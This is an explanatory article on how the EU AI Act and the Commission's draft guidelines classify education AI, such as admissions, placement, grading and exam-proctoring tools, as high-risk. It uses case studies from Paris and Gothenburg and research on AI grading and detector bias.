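# Education AI under the EU AI Act: high-risk classification, registration and what schools must do

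## What the AI Act is and why it lists education

The Artificial Intelligence Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Because it is a regulation, it directly binds companies, public bodies and individuals in every member state, without each country having to pass its own law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules have begun to apply in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which among other things postponed the rules that matter most to schools.

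Article 1, as the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces it, aims to create a single set of rules for selling and using AI across the Union and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. These two aims explain much of the rest of the Act. It treats AI much as EU law treats toys or lifts, as a product put on the market, so the heaviest duties fall on the seller and lighter ones on the school that buys it.

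The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that adds up marks using a formula someone typed in doesn't infer anything, so the Act doesn't cover it.

Software that does meet the definition is already common in European education. Four in ten people aged 16 to 24 in the EU used generative AI for their formal education in 2025, according to Eurostat data in the European Commission's *New reports examine how AI and digital technologies are shaping education* (2026). Only 29.7% of the EU teachers in TALIS 2024, an international survey of the profession, had taken part in professional development on AI in teaching. Neither figure measures how many schools use software to admit, grade or monitor students, which are the uses the Act regulates most strictly.

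### How the Act sorts AI

The Act sorts AI mostly by what people use it for, so the same model can be illegal in one product and almost unregulated in another. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

The Act bans nine practices outright. One is the use of AI to infer people's emotions in education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera system that guesses from pupils' faces whether they are upset has therefore been illegal in schools since February 2025. The Omnibus added the newest ban, which covers systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026.

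High-risk systems rank below banned ones and are legal only if the provider and the user meet a long set of conditions. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety check (the Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery). It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including biometrics, policing, migration and the courts. Education and vocational training is the third area, and the duties for high-risk systems in it apply from 2 December 2027.

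The next level carries only transparency duties. According to The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026), since 2 August 2026 providers and users of certain systems have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, or that an AI made or altered what they are looking at. For example, the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page lists a university chatbot that answers applicants' questions about entry requirements as not high-risk, but applicants should still know that they are dealing with an AI.

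All other AI systems carry minimal or no risk, and the Act does not regulate them, as the chart in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline shows. Other laws still apply, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) whenever a tool handles information about pupils. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It places duties on the companies that build them, so schools rarely deal with it directly.

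### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

Who must do what depends on three terms defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. To illustrate all three, suppose a company builds a program that reads pupils' essays and suggests marks, and a secondary school buys a licence for it.

The company is the **provider**, which is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A company that gives the program away is also a provider, and so is a school that commissions its own essay-marking program and runs it under the school's name.

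The school that bought the licence is the **deployer**, meaning whoever uses an AI system under their own authority. A teacher who marks essays with the program normally acts under the school's authority, so the school is still the deployer. The definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a pupil who runs the same program at home on a draft essay is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

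High-risk classification in education depends on a system's **intended purpose**, which is the use the provider intends for it, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and other statements, and technical documentation. If a company's brochure promises that its essay program will speed up the marking of end-of-year exams, the program is high-risk. If all the company's documents consistently limit the program to commenting on practice essays that never count towards a grade, it is not high-risk under the Commission's current interpretation. Two companies could therefore have very different obligations even if they sell nearly identical code.

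The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to stop providers from avoiding high-risk classification through careful wording. If a provider presents a system as useful for nearly anything and does not consistently limit it, the Commission will take the intended purpose to include high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a high-risk use only in the terms of service is not enough. If a company rules out exam marking in its terms but demonstrates it in a sales video, the system is high-risk. This reading has some effect on makers of general assistants, who market them for a wide range of uses.

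The provider makes the classification itself, before the system goes on the market, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the result. It is irrelevant whether any school has started using the program. It is also irrelevant to the Annex III test whether a teacher checks each suggested mark. Human involvement does not change what the system is for, the European Commission reasons, and human oversight is a condition that high-risk systems must meet, so it cannot also be the way out of the class. (Human involvement can matter to the narrow exemption for minor tasks.)

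The provider defines an AI system's intended purpose, but a school can use the system for something else. If a school sets final grades with a program intended only for practice, the provider's duties may pass to the school.

### The four uses in education

Point 3 of Annex III has four entries. In plain words, and following the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, they cover systems for:

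- (a) deciding who gets into an educational or vocational training institution, or which institution a person goes to;
- (b) evaluating what people have learned, including when the results steer what they learn next;
- (c) judging what level of education a person will receive or be able to enter;
- (d) watching for and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests.

The Commission's draft guidelines do not repeat the law's wording exactly. Entry (a) in the law mentions only institutions, but the guidelines add "or programmes", which brings in assignment to a particular course inside a school. They also omit the clause about steering learning from entry (b). Where the guidelines and the law differ, the law governs.

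Lawmakers explained in the Act's preamble why they listed education (European Commission, *Recital 56*). They welcomed AI in education as a way to promote good digital teaching and to let learners and teachers acquire digital skills, media literacy and critical thinking, but they gave two reasons for strict rules. First, a system that admits, grades, places or polices students may set the course of their education and careers, and so affect their ability to earn a living. Second, a badly designed or badly used system may intrude on students, violate their right to education, and repeat old patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities, or people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientation.

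The recital's argument is about what could happen to a person and how much it would matter, and it cites no studies or cases of harm. This is consistent with Article 7, which sets out the criteria the Commission must apply before adding a use to Annex III. These include how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out, how unequal the power is between them and the deployer, whether their age makes them vulnerable, and how easily the result can be reversed. Most of these criteria apply to a fourteen-year-old whose school marks exams by software.

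The Commission's 2021 proposal had only two entries for education, one on access and assignment to institutions and one on assessing students, including in admission tests. In an opinion from the European Parliament (2022), the rapporteur of the culture and education committee, who drafts its position, pointed to the growing use of AI in schools and proposed adding two more uses, monitoring students during tests and determining which area or programme a student should study. Exam monitoring is now entry (d). The other suggestion has no exact equivalent in the final text, though entry (c), on the level of education, comes close.

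The list is also closed, so a tool that fits none of the four entries is not high-risk under the education heading (point 3), however much it affects school life. On the Commission's reading, software that monitors corridors for bullying falls outside that heading, though it could fall under the biometrics heading if it identifies people at a distance.

Short of new legislation, the list can be changed only by a delegated act, a legal instrument that the Commission adopts under powers the Act grants it. The Commission may add or modify a use only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It may remove a use only if the system no longer poses significant risks and the removal does not lower the overall level of protection. The Act also requires an annual review of the list. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, describes a report,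 separate from the draft guidelines, on whether the high-risk and prohibited lists need updating. The Omnibus was new legislation and could have rewritten point 3, but it did not change its four entries.

### Who counts as an educational institution

All four entries apply only where an educational or vocational training institution is involved, and the Act does not define that term. Under the draft guidelines, it covers public and private institutions at every level from early childhood to higher education, as well as vocational training and adult education. Students can be any age and can learn in a classroom, online or both.

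The Commission's draft counts both formal and non-formal education. Formal education is the structured system that runs from primary school to university, sometimes with specialised technical and professional programmes. Non-formal education is any deliberate, voluntary and planned programme of personal and social education outside the formal curriculum, such as continuing education courses. The draft says educational institutions normally have accreditation or approval from an education authority, and may issue a certificate. The word "normally" leaves it unclear whether a commercial coding course without accreditation counts, since it looks like a planned non-formal programme but lacks the usual mark of an institution.

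The deployer does not have to be a school. A municipality that uses an algorithm to assign children to public schools is using AI in the context of educational institutions, and the Commission treats its system as high-risk.

Tools mainly for training staff fall outside point 3 of Annex III, because the people affected are employees. An AI system that a university uses to train its lecturers, for example, may instead come under point 4, on employment.

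National control over education does not change which school tools are high-risk. The EU treaties leave the organisation of schooling largely to member states, but the European Commission says the Act rests on the Union's power to regulate the single market, so a system's class is the same in every member state.

### What authority the draft guidelines have

Much of the detail comes from draft guidelines, so their legal standing matters. Article 6 of the Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that date and published a draft on 19 May. Public consultation ran until 23 July, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. As of early December 2026, no adopted version had appeared. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports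 that the Commission has promised one by the end of the year.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as stated in the draft. They will still carry weight in practice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects them to be followed by national market surveillance authorities, which are the bodies that would question a provider's classification. A provider may disagree with a Commission example, but it would be wise to have its reasons in writing.

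The examples in the guidelines can show a school whether its software is high-risk, but not whether using it is lawful. For example, an exam-monitoring tool may be listed as an ordinary high-risk system, but a university may still break data protection law in the way it uses the tool.

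## Tools for admission, school places and level of study

Point 3 covers software that sorts people by institution (entry (a)) and by level of study (entry (c)). To classify such a tool, a provider has to work out which decision its output is used for and whom that decision affects. Most of the European Commission's examples are classified as one would expect. The harder cases are tools that affect only whether a student can afford to attend, and programs that follow fixed rules and may not be AI.

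### Access, admission and assignment

The European Commission reads "access, admission or assignment" as the process that determines whether a person may enrol, gain entry or take a place in a specific course, programme or learning pathway. Software that only assesses applications for the people who decide is also covered if its output can influence the result.

The clearest example is software that a university uses to read applications, transcripts and test scores and determine who is eligible. An admissions officer can still admit an applicant to whom the software gives a low score, but the score can influence the decision, and the Commission considers that enough to make the software high-risk.

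Another example is a system that a municipality or region uses to assign children to public schools. It uses each child's home address, the catchment area boundaries and the number of free places at each school. It may also use parental status and whether a sibling already attends, or try to shorten journeys. The Commission regards this as profiling, which rules out the exemption for minor tasks.

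The same applies to a tool that a regional employment agency uses to match applicants to apprenticeships based on their school records, certificates and aptitude test results. Entry (a) also covers adults, since the Commission includes systems that match job seekers or employees with vocational training.

The Commission's addition of programmes to entry (a) affects selection within a school. Suppose a secondary school uses software to choose which of its pupils enter a bilingual stream. The pupils are already enrolled, so on a narrow reading the software assigns nobody to an institution. The Commission would call it high-risk, because its output directly affects a pupil's right to study in that stream. This view is reasonable, since the stream can matter as much to a pupil as the school, but a provider could contest it.

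The Commission also mentions assignment to a "subunit" of an institution. Read literally, this could cover software that divides 120 pupils among four parallel classes with the same curriculum. Such software barely affects anyone's right to study, so its provider can reasonably argue that it falls outside entry (a).

Measuring how a student is doing, apart from deciding admission or assigning a school place, falls under entry (b). The same testing program can fall under both entries if a college uses it to select applicants in spring and to grade students in winter.

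### Level of education

Entry (c) covers tools that assess the appropriate level of education for a person. According to the European Commission, these assessments serve two purposes. One is progression within a course of study, such as moving up a grade or into a higher-level course. The other is placement before a programme begins, to determine whether someone is ready for it and at what level they should start.

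A progression tool typically uses what a student already knows in a subject such as mathematics or a language to determine which course or training module should come next. It may also consider special needs and talents. In the Commission's example, a system steers a student gifted in mathematics towards calculus or number theory and recommends extra reading and writing support for a student with dyslexia.

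Placement tools usually rely on tests. The Commission lists one that recommends to teachers whether an incoming student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class, or decides whether the student should go on to higher education or vocational training. Both uses are high-risk, even though a school can move a student out of the wrong language class within weeks, while the choice between an academic and a vocational route may shape a working life. A tool that a vocational college uses to test applicants' level in mathematics, physics and engineering principles is also high-risk.

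The most sensitive example is a classifier for special education, because few other school tools would combine so much intimate information about a child. It recommends a programme and a level of support for each child, and it may draw on IQ tests, teachers' comments on behaviour, psychologists' reports and medical history.

Staff can reject the recommendation in all these cases, but the Commission still worries that a badly designed tool could misclassify students and damage their opportunities for years.

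Entry (c) overlaps with entry (a), since a tool that places students in an advanced course both assigns them to a course and judges their level. The overlap makes little difference because the duties are the same. The boundary with adaptive learning software matters more. The Commission excludes programs that only adjust the difficulty of the material to a pupil's performance, but includes programs that determine the next course or module. Many products could do both. A maths platform that only gives a pupil harder exercises is outside the high-risk class, but one that also recommends that the pupil skip a module may be inside it.

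### Tools outside the two entries

The European Commission gives four examples of tools that fall outside:

- a platform that suggests university programmes to secondary school students on the basis of their preferences and the topics they have chosen before;
- a tool that recommends courses or certifications for the next academic year to students who have described their own interests and career goals;
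- a university chatbot that answers general questions about entry requirements and how to apply;
- a system that analyses trends in the levels of education people reach after secondary school.

One test explains these examples, although the Commission never states it as a rule. A tool is covered if its output goes to the institution, or another body that decides, and bears on a decision about an individual. The two recommendation tools are not covered because their output goes to students, who use it to make their own decisions. The trend analysis and the chatbot are not covered either. Institutions and policymakers receive the trend analysis, but it concerns whole groups, and nobody gains or loses a place because of it. The chatbot gives everyone the same general information.

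A small change in how a tool is used can make it high-risk. If a university ranks applicants by the "fit" score from a programme-matching platform, the score affects admission. The case is less clear when a school counsellor looks at the same platform with a pupil. If the counsellor only gives advice, the pupil still decides. But where a school's advice determines which track a pupil may enter, a tool that shapes that advice is part of the decision.

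The chatbot example is also narrow. The Commission excluded the chatbot because it offers only general information and no personalised recommendations that could influence an admissions decision. A chatbot that reads an applicant's transcript and replies that they don't qualify no longer fits that description, though its answer goes only to the applicant and not to the university. The applicant may never apply as a result. A provider that wants to stay clearly outside the high-risk category should limit its chatbot to general answers.

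Under this test, a recommendation platform that steered girls away from engineering would fall outside both entries, because each girl would formally have made her own choice. This is a weakness, since lawmakers gave that kind of harm as a reason for regulating education.

### Why a scholarship tool counts

The European Commission also puts under entry (a) a system that uses people's income, expenses and family size to work out who is eligible for a scholarship. It reasons that the system determines access to the institution because it determines who gets financial help.

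Strictly speaking, a scholarship decision does not determine admission. The university decides separately who may enrol, and someone who is refused a scholarship can still attend if they find the money elsewhere. The Commission's argument rests on students who can't find it, for whom a refused grant has the same effect as a refused application. This works well for need-based grants, which the example describes. It is much weaker for a prize for the best thesis of the year, since the winner is already a student and would remain one without it.

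The limits of this reasoning are unclear. Student housing or a travel pass can also decide whether someone is able to attend, but the Commission mentions neither. Because the list in Annex III is closed, a court might be reluctant to extend it on the basis of such effects. Until the guidelines are final, the cautious course is to treat need-based scholarship tools as high-risk. A provider that doesn't treat tools for merit prizes as high-risk should write down why. Tools for public grants may also fall under point 5 of Annex III, which includes a separate entry for essential public benefits.

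Many scholarship offices only compare a family's income with a threshold, and software that does just this may not be AI.

### When a rule-based program is not an AI system

A system can be high-risk under the Act only if it is an AI system. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission says that not every automated decision-making system qualifies, and it refers to its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) for details. Neither document is binding.

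Because an AI system must infer, recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that are based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A program that awards a grant to every family below a certain income clearly fits this exclusion, because a person chose the threshold and the program applies it. Privacy World's *Understanding the scope of artificial intelligence AI system definition* (2025) lists further exclusions from the Commission's document, including simple predictors based on averages. A school that forecasts next year's applications by averaging those from the last five years is therefore not using AI.

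School places can be allocated in the same way. Under the City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement*, the system compares how much farther each child would have to travel to an alternative school and gives the place to the child with the larger difference. Suppose Maja and Omar apply for one place. Maja lives 400 metres from the school and 1,500 metres from the next nearest, a difference of 1,100 metres. Omar lives 300 metres from the school and 500 metres from the next nearest, a difference of 200 metres. Maja gets the place, although Omar lives closer. If two children tie, the computer draws lots. The computer only applies rules that people wrote.

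A program can fall under the Act even if it doesn't learn. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, and the European Commission confirms that this feature is optional. The Commission also counts "logic- and knowledge-based" systems as AI, meaning those that reason from facts and rules encoded by human experts. Its examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. A program that draws conclusions about a child's special needs from a large body of encoded expert knowledge could therefore be AI even if nobody trained it on data.

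Programs that allocate all school places at once are the most difficult to classify. A city might use software to search a vast number of possible allocations for the one with the shortest total journey to school. The Commission lists search and optimisation methods among AI techniques, but excludes systems that only speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. An allocation program could plausibly fit either description. The Commission sensibly warns against applying the definition of AI mechanically, but this gives a city little help in classifying its program.

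The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems add to the confusion. The school assignment system in their examples ensures compliance with zoning rules, and the apprenticeship tool applies "predefined eligibility criteria". Both sound like the rule-following programs that recital 12 excludes. The best way to reconcile the texts is to assume that the examples describe tools that also infer something, for instance by learning from past placements how much weight to give each characteristic. Otherwise the Commission would be classifying as high-risk something that the Act doesn't cover. The final guidelines could easily clarify this.

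In the meantime, a school or city can ask its supplier whether people chose every rule and weight or the software derived some of them from data. It can also ask whether any step uses a trained model, for example to score motivation letters. If a model scores the letters, adding up the points with a simple formula makes little difference, because the scoring is itself an assessment of applicants.

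### Assigning school places in Paris

Affelnet, the procedure that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools in Paris, is one such fixed-rule algorithm. Pupils rank the schools they want and receive points, including a bonus of 0, 400, 800 or 1,200 points that depends on the social index of their lower secondary school, according to the Académie de Paris' *Campagne Affelnet 2nde GT* (2026). The index reflects the parents' social category, and the bonus is meant to make schools more socially mixed.

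In the first round of 2025, 14,130 pupils ranked the general and technological track first, and 12,097 of them got a place in it, according to the Académie de Paris (2025), the city's state education authority. Of the 11,310 who went to public schools, about 91% got one of their top three choices, up from 88% the year before.

Families have fought over Affelnet in court for years. In July 2022 the administrative court in Paris ordered the education ministry to release each school's social index to a journalist whose requests it had twice refused, as Le Figaro's *Affelnet* (2022) reported. In 2025 several parents' associations went to the same court to challenge the rules for the coming school year. The order of the Tribunal administratif de Paris records their complaints, which included a 500-point bonus they considered discretionary, the lack of a tie-breaking rule, and the fact that not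 all families knew how the algorithm worked. The judge found, among other things, that the head of the authority had changed some schools' recruitment districts without involving the regional council, according to Café pédagogique, a French education news site. The fault lay in how officials had made the rules, so even a perfectly programmed algorithm would have reproduced it.

If officials fix all the points in advance, as they appear to, Affelnet is probably not an AI system. The AI Act would then not apply to it, even though it sorts thousands of teenagers a year by address and social background.

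### What went wrong in Gothenburg

An older Swedish case shows how much harm a simple program can do. In spring 2020 the city of Gothenburg replaced its administrators' spreadsheets with an algorithm and used it for 12,000 school placements, of which more than 1,000 were wrong, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022). The fullest account is by Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher and former lawyer, in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book from the Brussels think tank FEPS. Kronblad is a parent of one of the children and sued the city, so the account is not neutral, but the city's auditors confirmed its main points.

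Swedish law gives priority to the parents' choice of school, unless this would keep another child out of a school nearby. Where distance decides, it is measured along the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's program measured it in a straight line, although a wide river runs through the city. It gave about a hundred children from one central district places across the river, at schools that looked close on the map but took a tram, a bus and a boat to reach. Each wrong placement also took a place from a child living near that school, who then had to go somewhere else.

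The auditors reported in 2021 that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about the distance setting. The system had the wrong address for some schools. The authority had made only a few spot checks before publishing the results, partly because it feared staff would be tempted to alter individual decisions. The official who had formally made the decisions had not seen them.

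The city offered to correct the placements of 450 children whom it had sent more than eight kilometres from home, against its own rule. Kronblad writes in a separate article for FEPS (2025) that about 700 still had to complete lower secondary school in the wrong place.

Kronblad sued to have the court review the program itself, so that a ruling could help every affected child, not only those whose parents knew how to appeal. The city replied that the software had only supported human decisions, but offered no evidence for this. The court placed the burden of proof on Kronblad and did not accept an analysis of the actual placements as sufficient. Kronblad had asked for the code in about 20 emails and never received it. The appeal court and the Supreme Administrative Court both refused to take the case, even though Kronblad had by then submitted the auditors' report.

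Kronblad notes that the program was not AI and had no self-learning components. The lack of learning alone would not decide whether the Act covered it, but its main fault was a distance rule that people had chosen, and on that description the Act very probably would not cover it. The Act's duties on testing, human oversight and explanations would then not have applied. Families in the same position today would have to rely on data protection law and national administrative law. Swedish municipalities have been allowed to fully automate such decisions since July 2022.

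## Tools that grade work, guide learning or monitor exams

Enrolled students are most likely to encounter AI that marks their work, picks their next exercise or monitors their exams. Entries (b) and (d) of point 3 cover part of this software. The European Commission's draft interpretation excludes much of it, including most AI tutors and plagiarism checks on homework, though the exclusion of tutors is hard to reconcile with the wording of the law.

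### Assessment that counts towards a grade

Entry (b) concerns the evaluation of learning outcomes, which the European Commission describes as appraising what a person knows and can do against a relevant standard, such as a curriculum goal. The Commission distinguishes two kinds of assessment. **Summative** assessment leads to a grade or qualification, or closes a unit of teaching such as a term or a course. **Formative** assessment helps students improve during the teaching, mostly through exercises and feedback. The Commission considers only tools for summative assessment high-risk under entry (b), because only they strongly affect a student's later path.

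Intermediate grades count as summative, as the final exam does, if they enter the final grade or affect a student's academic standing. For example, if weekly quizzes make up 10% of the grade in a history course, software intended to mark them is high-risk, even though no single quiz could fail anyone. Software intended only for practice quizzes that are never recorded in the grade book is not high-risk, even if it processes the answers in the same way.

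Software that only proposes grades is also high-risk. The first example on the European Commission's education page is a system that analyses tests, quizzes and exams and proposes grades.

In the second, less obvious example, a learning assistant gives students feedback throughout a course and produces a report at the end of each unit, with grades, strengths and weaknesses. The Commission accepts that this supports formative assessment but still classifies the assistant as high-risk, because the teacher also uses the reports when deciding grades at the end of the period. Many classroom platforms produce such reports, so a provider that wants to stay outside entry (b) has to make clear that teachers should not use them for grading, and its sales material has to be consistent with that.

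Three example tools fall outside the entry. The first is a language app that students choose to use and that corrects their errors without leading to a recognised certificate. The second is a pronunciation tool whose suggestions go to the student and are not used in grading. The third is a learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD. It adapts the pace and format of the material, may read text aloud, and shows the teacher what support a student needs, which affects teaching but not grades.

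The Commission says that tools students use without their school requiring it should not be high-risk unless they lead to an officially recognised credential. This exclusion would not cover the language app if a school assigned it as homework, as many schools do with such apps. The app could still be formative, since requiring pupils to practise doesn't turn the practice into a grade, but it would become summative if the school awarded marks based on the app's score.

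A few tools related to grading, such as a calculator that averages marks, fall within the entry but may qualify for the exemption for minor tasks. When a teacher marks essays with a general chatbot, there is a separate question of who counts as the provider.

### Adaptive tutors and the steering clause

Only the draft guidelines exclude tutors. The law, in the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces, applies to software for assessing learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive maths program appears to do this. If a pupil gets seven out of ten fraction exercises wrong, the program compares the answers with what the curriculum expects, infers that the pupil has not mastered fractions, and sets easier ones the next day.

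The European Commission says evaluations can be used to steer learning automatically, for instance by recommending remedial modules or adaptive learning resources. Yet it confines the high-risk entry to summative assessment and excludes adaptive systems, intelligent tutors and learning analytics platforms. It says this follows from the words "evaluate learning outcomes", but doesn't explain what the steering clause is then for.

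A better argument for the same result is that "learning outcomes" can mean what a student has achieved by the end of a unit, rather than how the last exercise went. The steering clause would then cover software that marks an end-of-term test and uses the result to send a pupil to a remedial course, but not every program that adjusts its exercises. The Commission hints at this when it observes that summative evaluation can itself steer a student's learning, and the reading fits the preamble's focus on decisions that shape the course of a person's life. However, entry (b) does not mention grades, qualifications or the end of a unit, and lawmakers could easily have said so if they had wanted to cover only grading.

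Before the draft came out, some readers took the clause literally. The Rockefeller Institute (2025), a policy research body in New York State, listed adaptive tutoring systems and learning analytics dashboards as high-risk in a report on the Act and higher education, but the draft does not classify either as high-risk. The AI Accountability Lab had also concentrated on point 3, the education heading, in its *AIAL Feedback to European Commission's AI Act High-Risk Targeted Consultation* (2025), and asked the Commission to clarify undefined terms, uncertain scope and contradictions.

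A tutor that builds a picture of each pupil's strengths and weaknesses will often be profiling, and a listed system that profiles cannot use the exemption for minor tasks. If adaptive tutors came within entry (b), most of them would have the full set of duties, from an exam preparation platform to a spelling game for six-year-olds. That may be why the Commission limited what the entry covers instead of relying on the exemption.

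One argument for leaving tutoring programs out of the high-risk category is that each of their decisions has small consequences. A pupil who gets an exercise that is too easy can do a harder one tomorrow, and a teacher can overrule the program at any time. A refused school place or a failed exam is much harder to undo. Heavy duties could also drive small companies out of a field that the Act's preamble welcomes.

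Companies and assessment bodies mostly pressed for a narrower class of high-risk systems in the 2026 consultation. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that business groups feared the guidelines as a whole would cover too many systems, including general-purpose AI. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* addresses education more directly. The association, a professional body for digital assessment, wants strong safeguards where AI materially influences results or progression, and lighter treatment for AI that supports assessors. It asked the Commission for clearer examples to distinguish systems that determine results, those that make recommendations to people, and those that never evaluate an individual learner.

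The association mainly argues that regulated assessment already has examiner training, moderation, statistical monitoring and appeals, whether or not AI is involved. This is a fair point about exam boards, but it hardly applies to adaptive tutors, because nobody moderates the exercises they set and pupils cannot appeal against them. The association's middle category also fits poorly with the draft, under which even a system that only proposes grades to a teacher is high-risk.

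The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights organisation, argued the opposite. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the organisation said in its submission that formative assessment by AI can significantly influence what students achieve, so the Commission should treat it on a par with summative assessment. It also warned that people who formally keep the final decision may rely too heavily on the software's suggestions.

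For example, two pupils of equal ability might use an AI reading tutor that often misrecognises the speech of one of them, who has a strong regional accent. The tutor gives that pupil simpler texts all year. In June both sit the same test, a human marks it fairly, and the pupil with the accent does worse, having practised on easier material. The test is accurate and no high-risk system was involved at any stage. The harm came from many small decisions, each easy to reverse, that nobody had reason to question at the time.

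How often this happens is unknown. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation, found a "worrying lack of robust, independent evidence" on the effectiveness, safety and impact of education AI, from adaptive tutoring to exam monitoring. Neither critics nor companies can therefore show whether tutors do harm on a large scale. This matters for classification because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them and document the results, but places no such duty on providers of tutors outside that class. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms in 2025 and 2026, told the UK Parliament that oversight should move from checking documents to verifying how systems behave. Full high-risk duties would only partly achieve that, but providers of tutors outside the class don't even have to produce the documents.

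AI tutors change teachers' work as well as pupils', so teachers' unions also have an interest in them. ETUCE (2026), the European federation of education unions, raised concerns about workload, data protection and professional autonomy when it launched a handbook on AI for its member unions in November 2026. These concerns apply whether or not a tool produces a grade, and entry (b) was not designed to address them.

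On the wording alone, the critics have the stronger case, at least for tutors that continuously estimate what each pupil has mastered and use that to decide what the pupil studies next. The word "steer" seems too strong for a tool that only points out a wrong verb ending. Distinguishing between these two kinds of tool would fit the law better than the Commission's blanket exclusion of formative tools, and the final guidelines could still do so. Until then, a provider of an adaptive tutor can rely on the draft guidelines with some comfort, but a court would start from the law itself.

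### How closely AI grades match human grades

Studies of automatic grading usually compare the software's marks with those people have already given the same work. *Grading exams using large language models* (2025), by Jonas Flodén of the University of Gothenburg, did this with three master's-level exams. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, marked 463 exam responses at least three times each. About 70% of its final scores were within 10% of the teacher's, but it gave the same grade as the teacher in only 30% of cases and a neighbouring grade in another 45%. About a quarter of the exams were therefore two or more grades away. ChatGPT also avoided very high and very low scores, and it did worse on questions tied closely to the lectures.

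Flodén thinks two human examiners might well differ by similar amounts. An average error is also fairly easy to correct. If a program marks everyone half a grade too low, the school can adjust the scale.

Scoring errors that affect one group more than others are worse, because adjusting every score by the same amount does not remove the difference. In *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang of the US testing organisation ETS looked for such errors by having GPT-4o score about 13,000 essays by American school pupils on a six-point scale. They gave the model instructions but no sample essays. GPT-4o scored about 0.9 points lower than the human markers on average, and about 1.1 points lower on essays by Asian American pupils. The model was not told who wrote each essay, and the study could not establish why the gap was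 larger for Asian American pupils.

AI companies have since replaced both models with far stronger ones, so these error rates are weak evidence about products on sale today. A university can still use the same method to check whether a grading tool is fair, by running the tool on last year's scripts, comparing the marks group by group, and looking at the size of the largest errors as well as the average error.

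### Monitoring students during tests

Entry (d) covers systems for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". The European Commission reads each part of this phrase as a condition. The system must both monitor and detect. The behaviour must compromise the integrity of the test, for example through copying, plagiarism, collusion or tampering with exam papers. The behaviour must also take place during a test that leads to a grade or evaluation, in a controlled setting such as a written exam, an oral exam or another supervised real-time assessment.

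Online proctoring is the standard example of high-risk exam monitoring. While a student takes a certification exam at home, software looks for signs of forbidden notes or a second person by watching through the webcam, tracking the screen and analysing how the student types. The Commission also lists software that analyses behaviour in online exams for patterns that may indicate cheating. In-person monitoring is covered too, so a camera system that uses facial recognition and object detection to spot phones in an exam hall is high-risk.

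The requirement that a tool both monitor and detect excludes simpler tools. A webcam that records an exam for an invigilator to watch later monitors the student but detects nothing by itself. A program that locks the browser so students can't open other pages also seems to be excluded, since it prevents cheating without detecting it.

The Commission includes "asynchronous" monitoring, so software that analyses a recording the day after the exam is still covered, provided the student was under supervision when the behaviour happened. Checking homework for plagiarism is not covered, because the student wrote the essay unsupervised and the software compares the finished text with a database of existing work. A take-home exam appears to be excluded for the same reason, even if it counts for the whole grade. A proctored mock exam is probably excluded as well, because its result has no consequences.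 So are corridor cameras that look for bullying, because no test is going on.

### Detectors of AI-written text

The draft gives no example of a tool that estimates whether a student or an AI wrote a text, although teachers now worry most about this kind of checking. For homework, the closest comparison is the plagiarism checker, which also examines finished work that the student wrote unsupervised. An AI-text detector used this way should therefore also fall outside entry (d).

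AI detectors are harder to use fairly than plagiarism checkers. A plagiarism checker shows the teacher the source it found, so the teacher can compare the two passages. A detector gives only a probability, which leaves an innocent student with little evidence to rebut. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-written, but they were nearly always right about essays by American eighth-graders. Those detectors are now old, but a school still has to ask its supplier for error rates on students like its own.

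Some detectors could fall under other entries. If a detector is part of a proctoring suite, the Commission's rule on combined systems applies, and the suite is assessed as a whole. A stand-alone detector that a school runs on scripts from a supervised exam is harder to classify, because the forbidden behaviour took place during the test but the detector did not monitor anyone. Entry (b) could apply if the detector's score feeds into the mark, for example through a line for originality in the marking scheme. If the score only triggers a misconduct inquiry, entry (b) probably would not apply, because the detector evaluates the student's honesty and not what the student has learned.

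The high-risk rules protect a student whom proctoring software flags in an exam, but not a student accused of using AI in an essay worth half the grade, who may lose as much. The student accused over the essay has to rely on data protection law and the university's own appeal procedure.

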